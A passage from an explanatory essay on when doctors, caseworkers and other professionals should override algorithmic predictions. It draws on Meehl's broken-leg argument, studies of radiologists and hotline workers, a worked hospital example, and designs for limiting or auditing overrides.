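Lehman and colleagues selected these stories from 90 submissions, partly because they were entertaining, so we can't use them to estimate how often searches go wrong. But the stories show that an excellent score is weak evidence for a strange design until someone has measured its performance another way. The physicists who designed the gravitational-wave detectors described earlier had a similar problem and also responded by changing how they scored designs.

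### Repair or override?

These failures are the strongest objection to trusting an algorithm's measured record. An ordinary held-out test reliably catches coincidences, but it can give a high score to a model with any of the other faults.

By the opening section's definition, a record measured under the wrong conditions isn't a good one. But if people can wait until an algorithm fails to call its record bad, the claim that a good record deserves trust can never be disproved. An organization therefore has to say in advance what it has tested, including which hospitals and years the test patients came from, what treatment they had received and which outcome it measured. Many models that look impressive on held-out data would not meet this requirement.

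Most of these failures are faults in the model or in how people use it, and overriding single cases by feel is a poor way to correct them. An override helps one patient, and only if the doctor notices the problem, but many faulty outputs look normal. A radiologist who sees a high pneumonia score can't tell whether the network based it on the lungs or on a metal marker. When doctors used their discretion with the health-cost algorithm, they barely changed who got extra care, while changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of the bias.

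A hospital may be unable to fix a fault in a commercial product itself, and a new version may take months. Until then, a doctor using the unedited pneumonia model should ignore its low scores for all asthmatic patients. She would be overriding many outputs, but for a reason she can state and that applies equally to each of those patients.

If nobody can find out what a model has learned, it may be right to reject the whole model, as the researchers did in the 1990s. The neural networks they rejected were more accurate, on one set of records by a wide margin, but rejecting them was easier to defend than using them and relying on each doctor to notice the bad predictions.

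Systematic overrides may also reveal an error in the model, so *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends that hospitals record and analyze overrides. If doctors keep admitting asthmatic patients whom the model rates as low risk, the hospital should examine the model's asthma term.

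## When does a person have a good reason that the algorithm lacks?

A doctor who ignores the pneumonia model's low scores for asthmatic patients can name the fact that makes those scores misleading. In 1957, three years after his book comparing clinicians with formulas, Paul Meehl tried to work out when a person's reason is good enough to override a formula. His paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* describes a formula that gives a professor a 0.90 probability of going to the cinema. We then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so nobody would trust its prediction.

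### The marks of a broken leg

Meehl points to four features of this case. The broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check. A person with a newly broken leg will almost certainly stay at home. This is true whatever the person's age, sex or taste in films. Predicting this doesn't require a doubtful theory.

The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare. A researcher who fits a formula to a few hundred evenings may not find a single broken leg in the records, and so has no data for estimating its weight. If broken legs were common, the researcher could add them to the formula, and the person would no longer know anything the formula lacked. A reviewer who finds such an exception in every fifth case is therefore probably wrong about what counts as one, but if she is right, the algorithm needs another input.

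### Why the patient Jones is different

Meehl contrasts the professor with a patient called Jones. The statistics give Jones a 0.75 chance of responding to therapy, but his clinician, relying on a theory about mother-figures, expects him not to respond. This reason has none of the four marks. Two clinicians may disagree about whether the theory applies to Jones. Even if it does, the effect on therapy is uncertain and may vary from patient to patient. The theory itself is also open to dispute.

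The clinician might still be right. But to justify predicting failure, he has to show that Jones belongs to a subgroup of patients whose chance of responding is below 0.5. Showing that Jones's chance is below 0.75 is not enough.

Suppose 100 patients have the same statistical prediction as Jones, and 75 respond to therapy and 25 do not. These invented figures show how many of these patients fit the clinician's theory.

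| | Respond | Do not respond | Share who respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the theory | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Do not fit it | 60 | 15 | 80% |

In this example the theory is correct, since patients who fit it do worse. But predicting failure for all of them will be wrong 60% of the time, because responders outnumber the others three to one overall and the pattern is only twice as common among patients who fail (40%) as among those who respond (20%). It would have to be more than three times as common to make failure more likely than response. The professor's odds of going out are nine to one, so predicting that he will stay home requires even stronger evidence, and a broken leg is easily strong enough.

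Errors in recognizing the pattern weaken the evidence further. Suppose the theory is much stronger, so that it fits 20 of the 25 failures and still only 15 of the 75 successes. Only 43% of the patients who fit it now respond, so predicting failure for them would be right more often than not. But if the clinician classifies a quarter of patients wrongly, about 62% of the patients he believes fit the theory will respond. A strong theory doesn't help him here unless he can reliably tell which patients it applies to, which is why it matters that anyone can check whether a leg is broken.

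Meehl concludes that we should override a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". A cutoff of one half is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

His standard may be too strict. The 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm presumably relied on more than broken legs. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a fact that makes the algorithm 60% likely to be wrong justifies an override, even though its effect is far from certain. But it is hard to know that the figure is 60% and not 40%. A person can recognize a broken leg without statistics, but to judge a weaker reason she needs a record of how often it has been right before.

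### When the score is missing part of the file

The child-maltreatment hotline described earlier shows how private information can help. Workers at the hotline, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that a child will be taken from home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. The tool displays the highest score that either model gives any child in the family. If the score for removal from home is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

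For more than a year, a fault made some of the scores wrong, mainly because database searches returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes". A family with a long history could therefore look like one with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that workers investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

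Investigations also confirmed many of the workers' doubts. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers were therefore finding families that the visiting social workers also thought needed help, not just reproducing the score the tool should have shown.

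However, the tool was supposed to have much of the information that the workers had. They could see the correct history in the county's records, and they had heard the call itself. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, so they were used to judging a case from the file. The study is good evidence that people can notice when an algorithm has received bad data if they can see the data themselves, but weaker evidence that they could improve on the same algorithm when it works properly.

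In a 2022 reanalysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the fault did not affect cases at random. Other facts about a case partly predicted the size of the error in its score, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. The reanalysis also counted only 41 calls that the tool had flagged by mistake, so the difference between 66% and 57% is uncertain. Mistaken flags seemed to make workers more likely to investigate, but with so few cases this could be chance. The evidence that workers recognized scores that were too low is much stronger.

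### X-rays with and without the patient's history

Radiologists often have information that an image-reading AI lacks, such as the symptoms recorded in a patient's notes. A cloudy area on a chest X-ray may be pus, blood or other fluid. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely cause, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much this information helps. They asked 227 radiologists to read X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present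 and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

The researchers judged the answers by comparing them with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing the patient's history reduced the participants' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not reduce it significantly, although the participants moved their answers toward the AI's.

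The gain from the history is small and may be slightly overstated, because the five experts had also read the history. Anyone who sees the same notes as the experts is likely to agree with them more often, whether or not the experts are right. Still, the study found that the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, yet did not benefit from the AI on average.

The average includes both gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. They did harm when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist would have been confident without the AI that nothing was there. A radiologist who correctly combined the prediction with their own judgment would never expect to do worse for having seen it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that best explained the results. They found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little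 weight compared with their own opinion and treated the two as independent evidence.

If a person and an algorithm base their judgments on the same evidence, treating those judgments as independent counts the evidence twice. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in patients who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI finds the same shadow and also reports 50%. If the radiologist treats the AI's report as new evidence, she will multiply the odds by four again and get 80%. The right answer is still 50%, because both estimates rest on the same shadow.

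Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight could only reduce its benefit. Double counting can make a person's decisions worse than they would be without the prediction.

A radiologist who objects that she can see a shadow has no private information if the AI examined the same image. She may have read the image more skillfully, but most of the participants could not truthfully have claimed that. Her knowledge of the patient's cough is private information. The AI's advice can likewise overlap with what the person already knows. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that the benefit of the advice depends partly on how much it adds to that knowledge.

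### A test for extra knowledge

An organization can check whether its experts know anything useful that is missing from an algorithm's data, even if it doesn't know what that might be. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this by comparing cases that look identical to the algorithm.

Suppose two patients arrive with internal bleeding, and the algorithm's inputs are the same for both. The doctor admits Ann to hospital and sends Beth home. Ann later needs an urgent procedure and Beth recovers. If the doctor had no useful information beyond those inputs, she was just as likely to have made the opposite choice, which would have been wrong for both patients. One correct choice could easily be luck. But if the doctor chose correctly in nine of ten such pairs, luck is a poor explanation, because coin tosses would do that well only about 1% of the time.

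If the doctor treated both patients in a pair alike, or both patients had the same outcome, swapping the two decisions would not change the number of mistakes, so that pair provides no evidence. The full test goes through all the pairs many times, randomly swapping decisions within them, and counts how often the shuffled decisions are at least as accurate as the real ones. If they almost never are, the doctors must have been using something that the algorithm lacks.

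Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for facts such as blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts the score uses. In 44 of the pairs, both the decisions and the outcomes differed. The doctors had chosen correctly in 42 of those 44, more than in any of the 1,000 random reshufflings.

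The doctors may have known, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include these drugs, and the hospital's records may not list them. This fact resembles a broken leg in most ways, since it is objective and rests on well-established medicine, but it doesn't make serious bleeding nearly certain.

We can compare the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score. A decision counts as right if the doctor or rule admitted a patient who had a bad outcome, or sent home one who did not. A bad outcome means the patient needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days, or came back to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

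| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Right decisions | Bad outcomes admitted | Others sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

According to guidelines, patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home. A hospital that always followed this rule would have made more correct decisions than its doctors did, while missing only slightly more dangerous cases. Although the doctors had real knowledge that the rule didn't use, their decisions were arguably no better.

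These results are compatible because a person can have valuable information and use it crudely. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that is roughly the sum of two quantities. The algorithm is given only the first, while the expert sees both but notices only whether each is positive or negative. Suppose the first is +5 and the second is −1, so the outcome is about 4. The algorithm predicts 5. The expert counts one plus and one minus and predicts 0, which is much further off. But she knows the second quantity is negative, and the algorithm has no data on it, so the best forecast would start from the algorithm's 5 and subtract a little.

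If experts pass the test, there is therefore reason to find out what they know and perhaps add it to the algorithm's data. Passing does not show that their overrides are worth having. Failing is evidence against giving them wide discretion, although a small study can miss real knowledge.

The test can also mislead if the decision affects the outcome. If being in hospital itself makes patients more likely to get an urgent procedure, the doctor who admitted them will get credit for predicting something she helped to cause. In these hospitals, a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, who choose which students to help in order to change how those students do. The researchers treat a positive result as necessary to show expertise, but not as proof of it.

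### Giving the same weight every time

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, identify one way people waste what they know. They suspected that people who see an algorithm's forecast settle on a fixed compromise between that forecast and their own, whether or not they know something about the case that the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose a shop manager always settles halfway between the algorithm's forecast and her own. The algorithm forecasts sales of 500 umbrellas. The manager knows about a promotion that will add 200, so her own forecast is 700, and she settles on 600, which leaves out half of the promotion's effect. For scarves, the algorithm again forecasts 500. She has no special knowledge, but her guess is 400, so she settles on 450 and probably makes the forecast worse. She should have used 700 for the umbrellas and left the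 scarves at 500.

This manager needs to treat the two products differently. Telling her to trust the algorithm more would improve her scarf forecasts but make her umbrella forecasts worse, and telling her to trust it less would do the reverse.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants did tend to use a constant weight, which raised their errors by 20 to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, though not how it used them. This reduced errors by 25%, presumably because people could see which of their own facts were already in the forecast. In a third, they encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced errors by 34%.

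Changing the question can have a similar effect. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it lacks, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The paper proves that this gives more accurate predictions in a model where people make random errors. A manager who forecasts umbrella sales from scratch can make mistakes about the season, the price and last year's sales, all of which the algorithm may already handle well. If she estimates only the effect of the promotion, she has fewer chances to make a mistake.

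People may also misjudge how good their information is. In work on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. If this is true elsewhere, reassuring people about an algorithm's accuracy will address the smaller part of the problem.

### Overriding a prediction you accept

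A person can also have a good reason to override an algorithm whose prediction she believes. Pennsylvania law requires the hotline to investigate certain calls, including those about bodily injury or sexual abuse. Suppose such a call gets a score of 2, and the social worker who visits finds a safe and happy family. The low score was accurate, but the hotline was still right to investigate because the law required it.

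Consent works the same way. A model may correctly estimate that a patient has a 90% chance of benefiting from an operation, but if he understands this and refuses, the surgeon must not operate. Mercy can also justify an exception where the law allows it. A parole board might release a dying prisoner so that he can spend his last weeks with his family, even if it accepts that his risk of reoffending is above its usual limit.

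Sometimes the algorithm's designers have left out a cost. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2010 study of store managers who could improve on an ordering algorithm by considering the cost of handling goods in the store. The algorithm may predict demand perfectly and still recommend an order that creates too much work. This kind of omission is the easiest to fix permanently, since the company can measure the cost and add it to the algorithm.

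Fairness is harder to assess. In the 2022 reanalysis of the hotline, workers using the tool investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls, a gap of 9 percentage points. If the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen them by score alone, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. Workers followed the score about equally for both groups, so the smaller gap came from the other things they considered. But the study does not show that they were trying to be fair, and a smaller gap does not prove that their decisions were fairer, because fairness also depends on which children were in danger.

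Accuracy figures cannot refute reasons like these. The earlier section on the cost of overrides gave the expected value of an override as pG − (1 − p)L, where p is the chance that the algorithm is wrong, G the gain from correcting it and L the loss from overriding a right answer. Suppose the override also does some good, V, whether or not the algorithm is right, such as respecting a patient's refusal. The override is then worth making if

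pG − (1 − p)L + V > 0.

If V is greater than L, this is true even when p is zero. Someone could prove that the algorithm never makes a mistake, and the override would still be justified. Better data on its accuracy change p, but they cannot tell anyone how large V should be. (Some obligations, such as the duty to get consent, are probably better understood as limits on what anyone may do than as a quantity to add to the others.)

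Accuracy data can still help people estimate the harm from acting on such a reason. If a hotline decides to investigate fewer families from poor districts because it considers the present burden unfair, it can estimate how many endangered children it will miss as a result. That estimate alone can't determine whether the change is right, but the people deciding ought to know it.

Some complaints about fairness are partly complaints about accuracy. The health-cost algorithm described earlier was unfair to Black patients because it predicted the wrong outcome, and researchers could show this with medical records.

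A person unsure what kind of reason she has can imagine that the prediction is exactly right and ask whether she would still override it. The surgeon would still refuse to operate without consent. The clinician who doubts that Jones will respond to therapy would drop his objection, so he is disputing the prediction and should be willing to have his record checked.

People who override for reasons of value should say so, and not claim that they doubt the prediction. If a doctor records "score seems too high" when the patient has refused treatment, anyone who later checks her overrides will count this one as a bad forecast. Her hospital might then take away discretion that she was using properly, or retrain its model to correct an error that the model never made.

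Stating the reason openly also lets other people challenge it. A defendant can argue that a judge has misread the law, and a county's voters can object to its idea of fairness, but neither can easily dispute a judge's or an official's feeling that the score was wrong. Hiding the reason can protect bad motives too. A judge who detains someone because an election is near has a strong incentive to describe this as concern about risk.

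The opposite temptation is to call a poor prediction a matter of principle, because accuracy figures cannot refute a principle. One safeguard is to ask whether the person applies the principle consistently. A parole board that shows mercy to one dying prisoner should show it to others with similar illnesses and risks, including those its members dislike. If the board cannot say which other prisoners its reason covers, it is probably not acting on a principle.

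## How should a person or an institution decide whether to override?

Suppose Mr. Novak, 71, comes to a hospital with pneumonia. The hospital's algorithm labels him low risk and recommends sending him home, but his doctor, Lena Ortiz, thinks he looks too ill to go. This case and its figures are invented. The hospital tested the algorithm on patients it sent home last year, so the test matches the decision Dr. Ortiz faces. Of those labeled low risk, 3% became dangerously ill within a week.

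### What kind of objection is it?

Dr. Ortiz should start by naming her objection, because each kind calls for a different response.

| Objection | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | He takes a drug that weakens the immune system | Find out whether the algorithm has this fact and how much it changes the risk |
| Bad input data | His recorded oxygen level is misleading | Correct it and run the algorithm again |
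| Doubt about use | The algorithm learned from patients who all got intensive care | Ignore the label for every such patient until someone has tested it |
| Value | He is terrified of spending the night alone | State the value, and do not claim that the label is wrong |
| Surprise alone | He looks ill | Look for a fact or a cheap check, and otherwise usually accept the label |

At first, her only reason to doubt the label is her surprise. She considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as a needless admission, so by the override threshold derived earlier she should admit him if the label has more than a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of being wrong. Testing put that chance at 3%. Her surprise would justify admitting him only if she were at least 3.2 times as likely to be surprised by a wrong label as by a right one. She may be, but she has no record to check.

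Dr. Ortiz tries to work out what is bothering her. Mr. Novak runs out of breath in the middle of sentences, yet his record shows a normal oxygen level of 96%. A nurse remembers taking that reading while he was breathing extra oxygen through a mask. She now has a specific objection, that the algorithm received bad data.

### Facts the algorithm already had

Mr. Novak's age worries her too, but the algorithm uses age, so his label already reflects it. If she counted it again, she would make the same mistake as the radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

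The algorithm also uses the oxygen level, but its data don't show whether a patient was wearing a mask. If Dr. Ortiz could correct the reading and run the algorithm again, the disagreement might disappear. This hospital's software locks the data when a patient arrives, so she has to estimate the effect herself.

A review of last year's cases found that staff had taken the reading while the patient was on extra oxygen in 30% of cases with wrong low-risk labels and 5% of those with right ones. That ratio of six raises the odds of an error from 3:97 to 18:97, a probability of about 16%, which is high enough to justify admitting him. Any ratio above 3.2 would lead to the same decision.

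### When is it worth checking first?

Before she overrides the label, Dr. Ortiz should ask whether she can check it. Suppose a check costs c, including any harm from the delay, and always reveals whether the algorithm is right. As before, p is the chance that the algorithm is wrong, G is the gain from a correct override and L is the loss from a mistaken one. She has three options, with these expected values compared with accepting the output:

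- Accept the output: 0
- Override it at once: pG − (1 − p)L
- Check, then override only if the algorithm is wrong: pG − c

Checking beats accepting if c is less than pG, which is the gain she would expect to miss by accepting. It beats overriding at once if c is less than (1 − p)L, the loss she would expect from a mistaken override. A decisive check is therefore worth making when

c < pG and c < (1 − p)L.

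If p is 0.4 and G and L are both 100, the limits are 40 and 60, so any check that costs less than 40 is worth making. At a cost of 10, checking has an expected value of 30, while overriding without a check has an expected loss of 20. A reviewer in this position should check the algorithm's answer before accepting or overriding it.

Checks are worth most when the decision is close. With the same stakes, a check is worth up to 50 when p is one half, but only 1 when p is 1% or 99%, because a reviewer who is nearly certain will rarely learn anything that changes her decision.

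For Mr. Novak, suppose a needless admission means a loss of 10 and a correct one a gain of 100. With p at 16%, the limits are about 16 and 8, so a decisive check would be worth up to 8. Dr. Ortiz can take off his mask, wait and measure his oxygen again, for a loss of perhaps 1. This check isn't decisive, because some patients with a low reading would recover at home. Suppose the reading falls in 90% of the patients who would become dangerously ill and 20% of the others. If she admits him only if the reading falls, her expected gain is 0.157 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.843 × 0.2 × 10, or about 12.4 before subtracting the loss from the check, compared with 7.2 for admitting him at once. This check is therefore worth up to about 5, less than a decisive one but well above the loss of 1.

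The reading falls to 88%. The chance that he would become dangerously ill at home is now about 46%, so Dr. Ortiz admits him. Although that chance is below half, the override is clearly right because missing an emergency would be much worse than wasting a bed. If the reading had stayed normal, the chance would have dropped to about 2%, and she should have accepted the label.

### Recording the override

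Dr. Ortiz writes down her reason, "oxygen measured on a mask", and a prediction that somebody can score later. She gives a 70% chance that the patient will still need extra oxygen tomorrow. Nobody could score a prediction that he would have become dangerously ill at home, because he isn't at home.

One common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Mr. Novak still needs oxygen, her penalty is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. If he doesn't, it is 0.7 squared, or 0.49. Over many patients, the hospital can compare her average penalty with that of someone who always states the average rate. If hers is no lower, her predictions are no more useful than the average rate.

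She should also report the problem with the mask. Adding a box for the mask to the software would correct the scores of patients whose doctors never notice the problem, and doctors would no longer need to override scores for this reason.

### Checking a proof, a design or a prediction

A mathematical proof can be checked much more strictly than Mr. Novak's oxygen reading. Someone translates the theorem and its proof into a formal language such as Lean, and a computer verifies that every step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms, regardless of how strange the argument looks to a mathematician.

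However, the check covers only the formal statement. For example, a formal theorem about all prime numbers divisible by four is true whatever it claims about them, because no such numbers exist. A careless translation can turn a hard theorem into an empty one like this, and the computer will accept the proof. A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper.

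OpenAI has released two sets of AI-generated proofs that show that checking proofs in Lean saves readers work but still leaves some for them to do. In August 2026 it published ten results, and according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company helped to formalize the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness. noze's blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the release lists twelve main formal statements, so a reader who wants to check the translation into Lean can read those instead of 249 pages. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which Lean can't detect because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

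The second release, on October 6, 2026, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors.

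Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI corrected 14 more after an internal audit, and that a company representative said about 50% of the results were published without full verification. The independent group of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the findings, and mathematicians have yet to confirm the most famous claims.

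The three withdrawals out of 722, or 0.4%, reflect only the errors found in one day, and the error rate among the unverified half is unknown. A quick reading can't settle whether a result is correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found one manuscript so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one major result "a serious hallucination". Either reaction might be justified, but neither identifies a false step.

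The rule for checking first makes sense here, because a mathematician who builds on one of the unverified results could lose years of work if it is false, and usually loses little by waiting for a formal check. Waiting doesn't mean rejecting the result. Once a proof has passed and someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the claim, the proof's strangeness is no longer a reason to doubt that it is correct.

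Simulation is usually the cheapest way to check a design, but rerunning the simulator that guided the search may repeat the same mistakes, as Feldt found with his aircraft brakes. An independently built simulator is better, and a physical prototype is better still. Engineers can run these checks from cheapest to most expensive and stop when a design fails.

Individual predictions are harder to check. A hospital can learn how often an algorithm's labels are wrong by trying it on new patients, but this doesn't show whether Mr. Novak's label is wrong. Dr. Ortiz needed evidence about him, and she found it partly because a nurse happened to remember the mask. Few doctors have the time or the data to repeat her calculation for every patient, so the hospital has to write some of the procedure into its rules.

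### Small adjustments

One option is to let people change an algorithm's output, but only a little. Dietvorst and colleagues found that this made people more willing to use a model, then tested how much freedom people need. They asked 816 people to predict students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts.

| Largest change allowed | Chose to use the model | Average change by those who used it |
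|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People were about as willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could change them by 10. All three groups who could make changes were more accurate than the group who couldn't, because more of them used the model, not because their changes improved its forecasts. A firm that can require its staff to follow a model would therefore gain less from allowing small changes.

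The design also prevents people from fully correcting large errors. The strictest limit allows a change of 2 percentiles, so an error of 40 percentiles can shrink only to 38. Small adjustments may satisfy people's wish for some control, but they can't correct a broken-leg case, so an organization that uses them needs a separate way to make large, documented exceptions.

### A limited number of overrides

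An organization could instead let people make large changes but limit how many they make. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 1,040 people to rank American states by their number of airline passengers. One group could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. They were far more likely to use the model than people who couldn't change it (77% compared with 47%), but were no more accurate on average. A group that could move every forecast by up to five places did somewhat better than either.

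A limit of half the cases is generous, and a stricter one might work better. The reviewer described earlier did more good than harm when she overrode the algorithm only in the 40 cases where she felt very sure. But if the hospital allowed her 40 overrides and she used them on her first 40 objections, with the usual 40% of them right, she would correct 16 errors and overturn 24 right answers. She would lose 8 right answers on balance, fewer than the 20 she would lose by making all 100 overrides, but following the algorithm every time would still be better.

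A person with a limited number of overrides has to decide whether to use one now or save it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out the best policy for a caseworker who assigns scarce housing. The default rule gives a place to the neediest household, and an override gives it to a household that would benefit more. The caseworker should override only if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of keeping the override for later.

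Suppose a decision-maker has one override left and two cases to go. An override would gain nothing in half of all cases, 10 in a quarter and 90 in the other quarter. Saving it for the last case would gain 25 on average, so she should use it now only for a gain of more than 25. With three cases to go, she should hold out for more than 41, because she will have two further chances of a large gain. But if useful overrides gained 45 or 55 instead of 10 or 90, she should take the first one that came up, since waiting could gain little more. Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often the best policy uses overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their overall size.

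Pokharel and colleagues assume a caseworker who knows exactly what each override would achieve, but real reviewers don't know this. The researchers also examined housing records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014 and inferred the usual rule from caseworkers' decisions. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and caseworkers were less likely to deny people the scarcer kind of housing when places had recently opened up. This suggests that people ration their overrides, although staffing and the mix of cases could also explain the Monday pattern. Nobody in St. Louis had set a limit on overrides, so the records can't show whether a limit would help.

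A limit on overrides should also exclude those made for some of the best reasons, namely legal duties, consent and plain broken-leg cases. If a patient refuses surgery, the surgeon can't operate just because the hospital has used up its overrides for the month.

### Advice where people are unsure

A designer can also change the advice so that people have less reason to override it. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment, participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. The researchers told every participant that all the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications.

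The algorithm that was most accurate on its own recommended hiring four of the five personality types. But participants didn't need help with engineers, so McLaughlin and Spiess designed another version that based its advice only on the sales and communications applicants. This version recommended rejecting one of those four types. They also tested versions that gave no advice on some applicants.

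| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate algorithm by itself | 76.2% |
| The same approach, with no advice on some applicants | 78.8% |
| Designed for sales and communications | 81.6% |
| Designed for sales and communications, with no advice on some applicants | 80.1% |

Participants with the best version went against its advice more often than those with the most accurate algorithm (26% of the time compared with 20%), yet they made better decisions. They could safely ignore bad advice about engineers because they knew that all engineers were good. The result supports designing advice for cases where people are unsure. The best version gave advice on every applicant, though, so the result doesn't show that an algorithm should withhold advice when people are sure.

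Few workplaces divide information so neatly or tell people exactly what the algorithm has. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest designing such advice from past decisions that people made without help. The designer looks for the kinds of cases in which reversing people's decisions would have improved results on average, and gives advice only in those. The advice will do no harm on average if people are at least as likely to follow it when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right. But the designer has to know what would have happened under the opposite decision, and courts and employers often don't know that.

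### Showing the algorithm's uncertainty

A single score can make an algorithm look more certain than it is. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict whether a selective American university would admit an applicant. They used the same method for both, but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, yet they gave different scores on a ten-point scale to 73% of the 19,545 applicants.

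For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Where the models disagreed, applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officers seem to have mostly relied on their own judgment. However, the true effect could plausibly be as large as 1.1 points, which would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter, since only about 4% of these applicants got in.

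The officers did not know that the models disagreed, so the experiment does not test whether showing uncertainty improves decisions, but it does show how much a single score can leave out. As an easy check, a hospital could run a second model of similar accuracy and show doctors when the two disagree, which might help them decide when to investigate further. Flagging uncertain predictions or leaving them out may also help, because the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did worse when they saw uncertain AI predictions.

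### Discretion by track record

Meehl proposed letting people's records determine how much discretion they get. A hospital has reason to allow a doctor more overrides if hers usually turn out to be right, and to ask her for stronger evidence if they are usually wrong. Unlike a uniform limit, this treats the better bail judges differently from the weaker ones.

Such a record takes a long time to build. Suppose the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and 60% of a doctor's overrides are right. After 50 overrides she will have about 30 successes, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 10% of the time. After 100 overrides and 60 successes, that chance falls to about 3%. A doctor who makes two overrides a month would need more than four years to reach 100, and by then the hospital might have replaced the algorithm.

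Comparing many people makes luck a bigger problem. If a hospital has 20 doctors with no skill at overriding, there is a 44% chance that at least one of them will get 60 or more out of 100 overrides right. So the hospital should test a promising doctor on new cases before giving her more freedom.

The hospital can build up records faster if it pools them by reason as well as by person. If 30 doctors each override a few labels because of a mask, the hospital may know within months how reliable that reason is. If it proves reliable, the hospital could tell all its doctors to act on it, including those who have never overridden a label.

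Judging doctors by their success rate can also discourage useful overrides. A doctor who overrides only when the algorithm is obviously wrong will have an excellent success rate but may miss many errors that she could have corrected. When missing an error would do much more harm than an unnecessary override, a doctor may be right, as Dr. Ortiz was, to make overrides that usually turn out to be unnecessary. The hospital should add up the gains and losses from overrides, not just count the successes.

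### Random audits

Any record is incomplete if an override prevents people from learning the outcome. In the feedback trap example, the doctor stopped ordering the biopsies that an algorithm recommended, so no one could learn what they would have shown.

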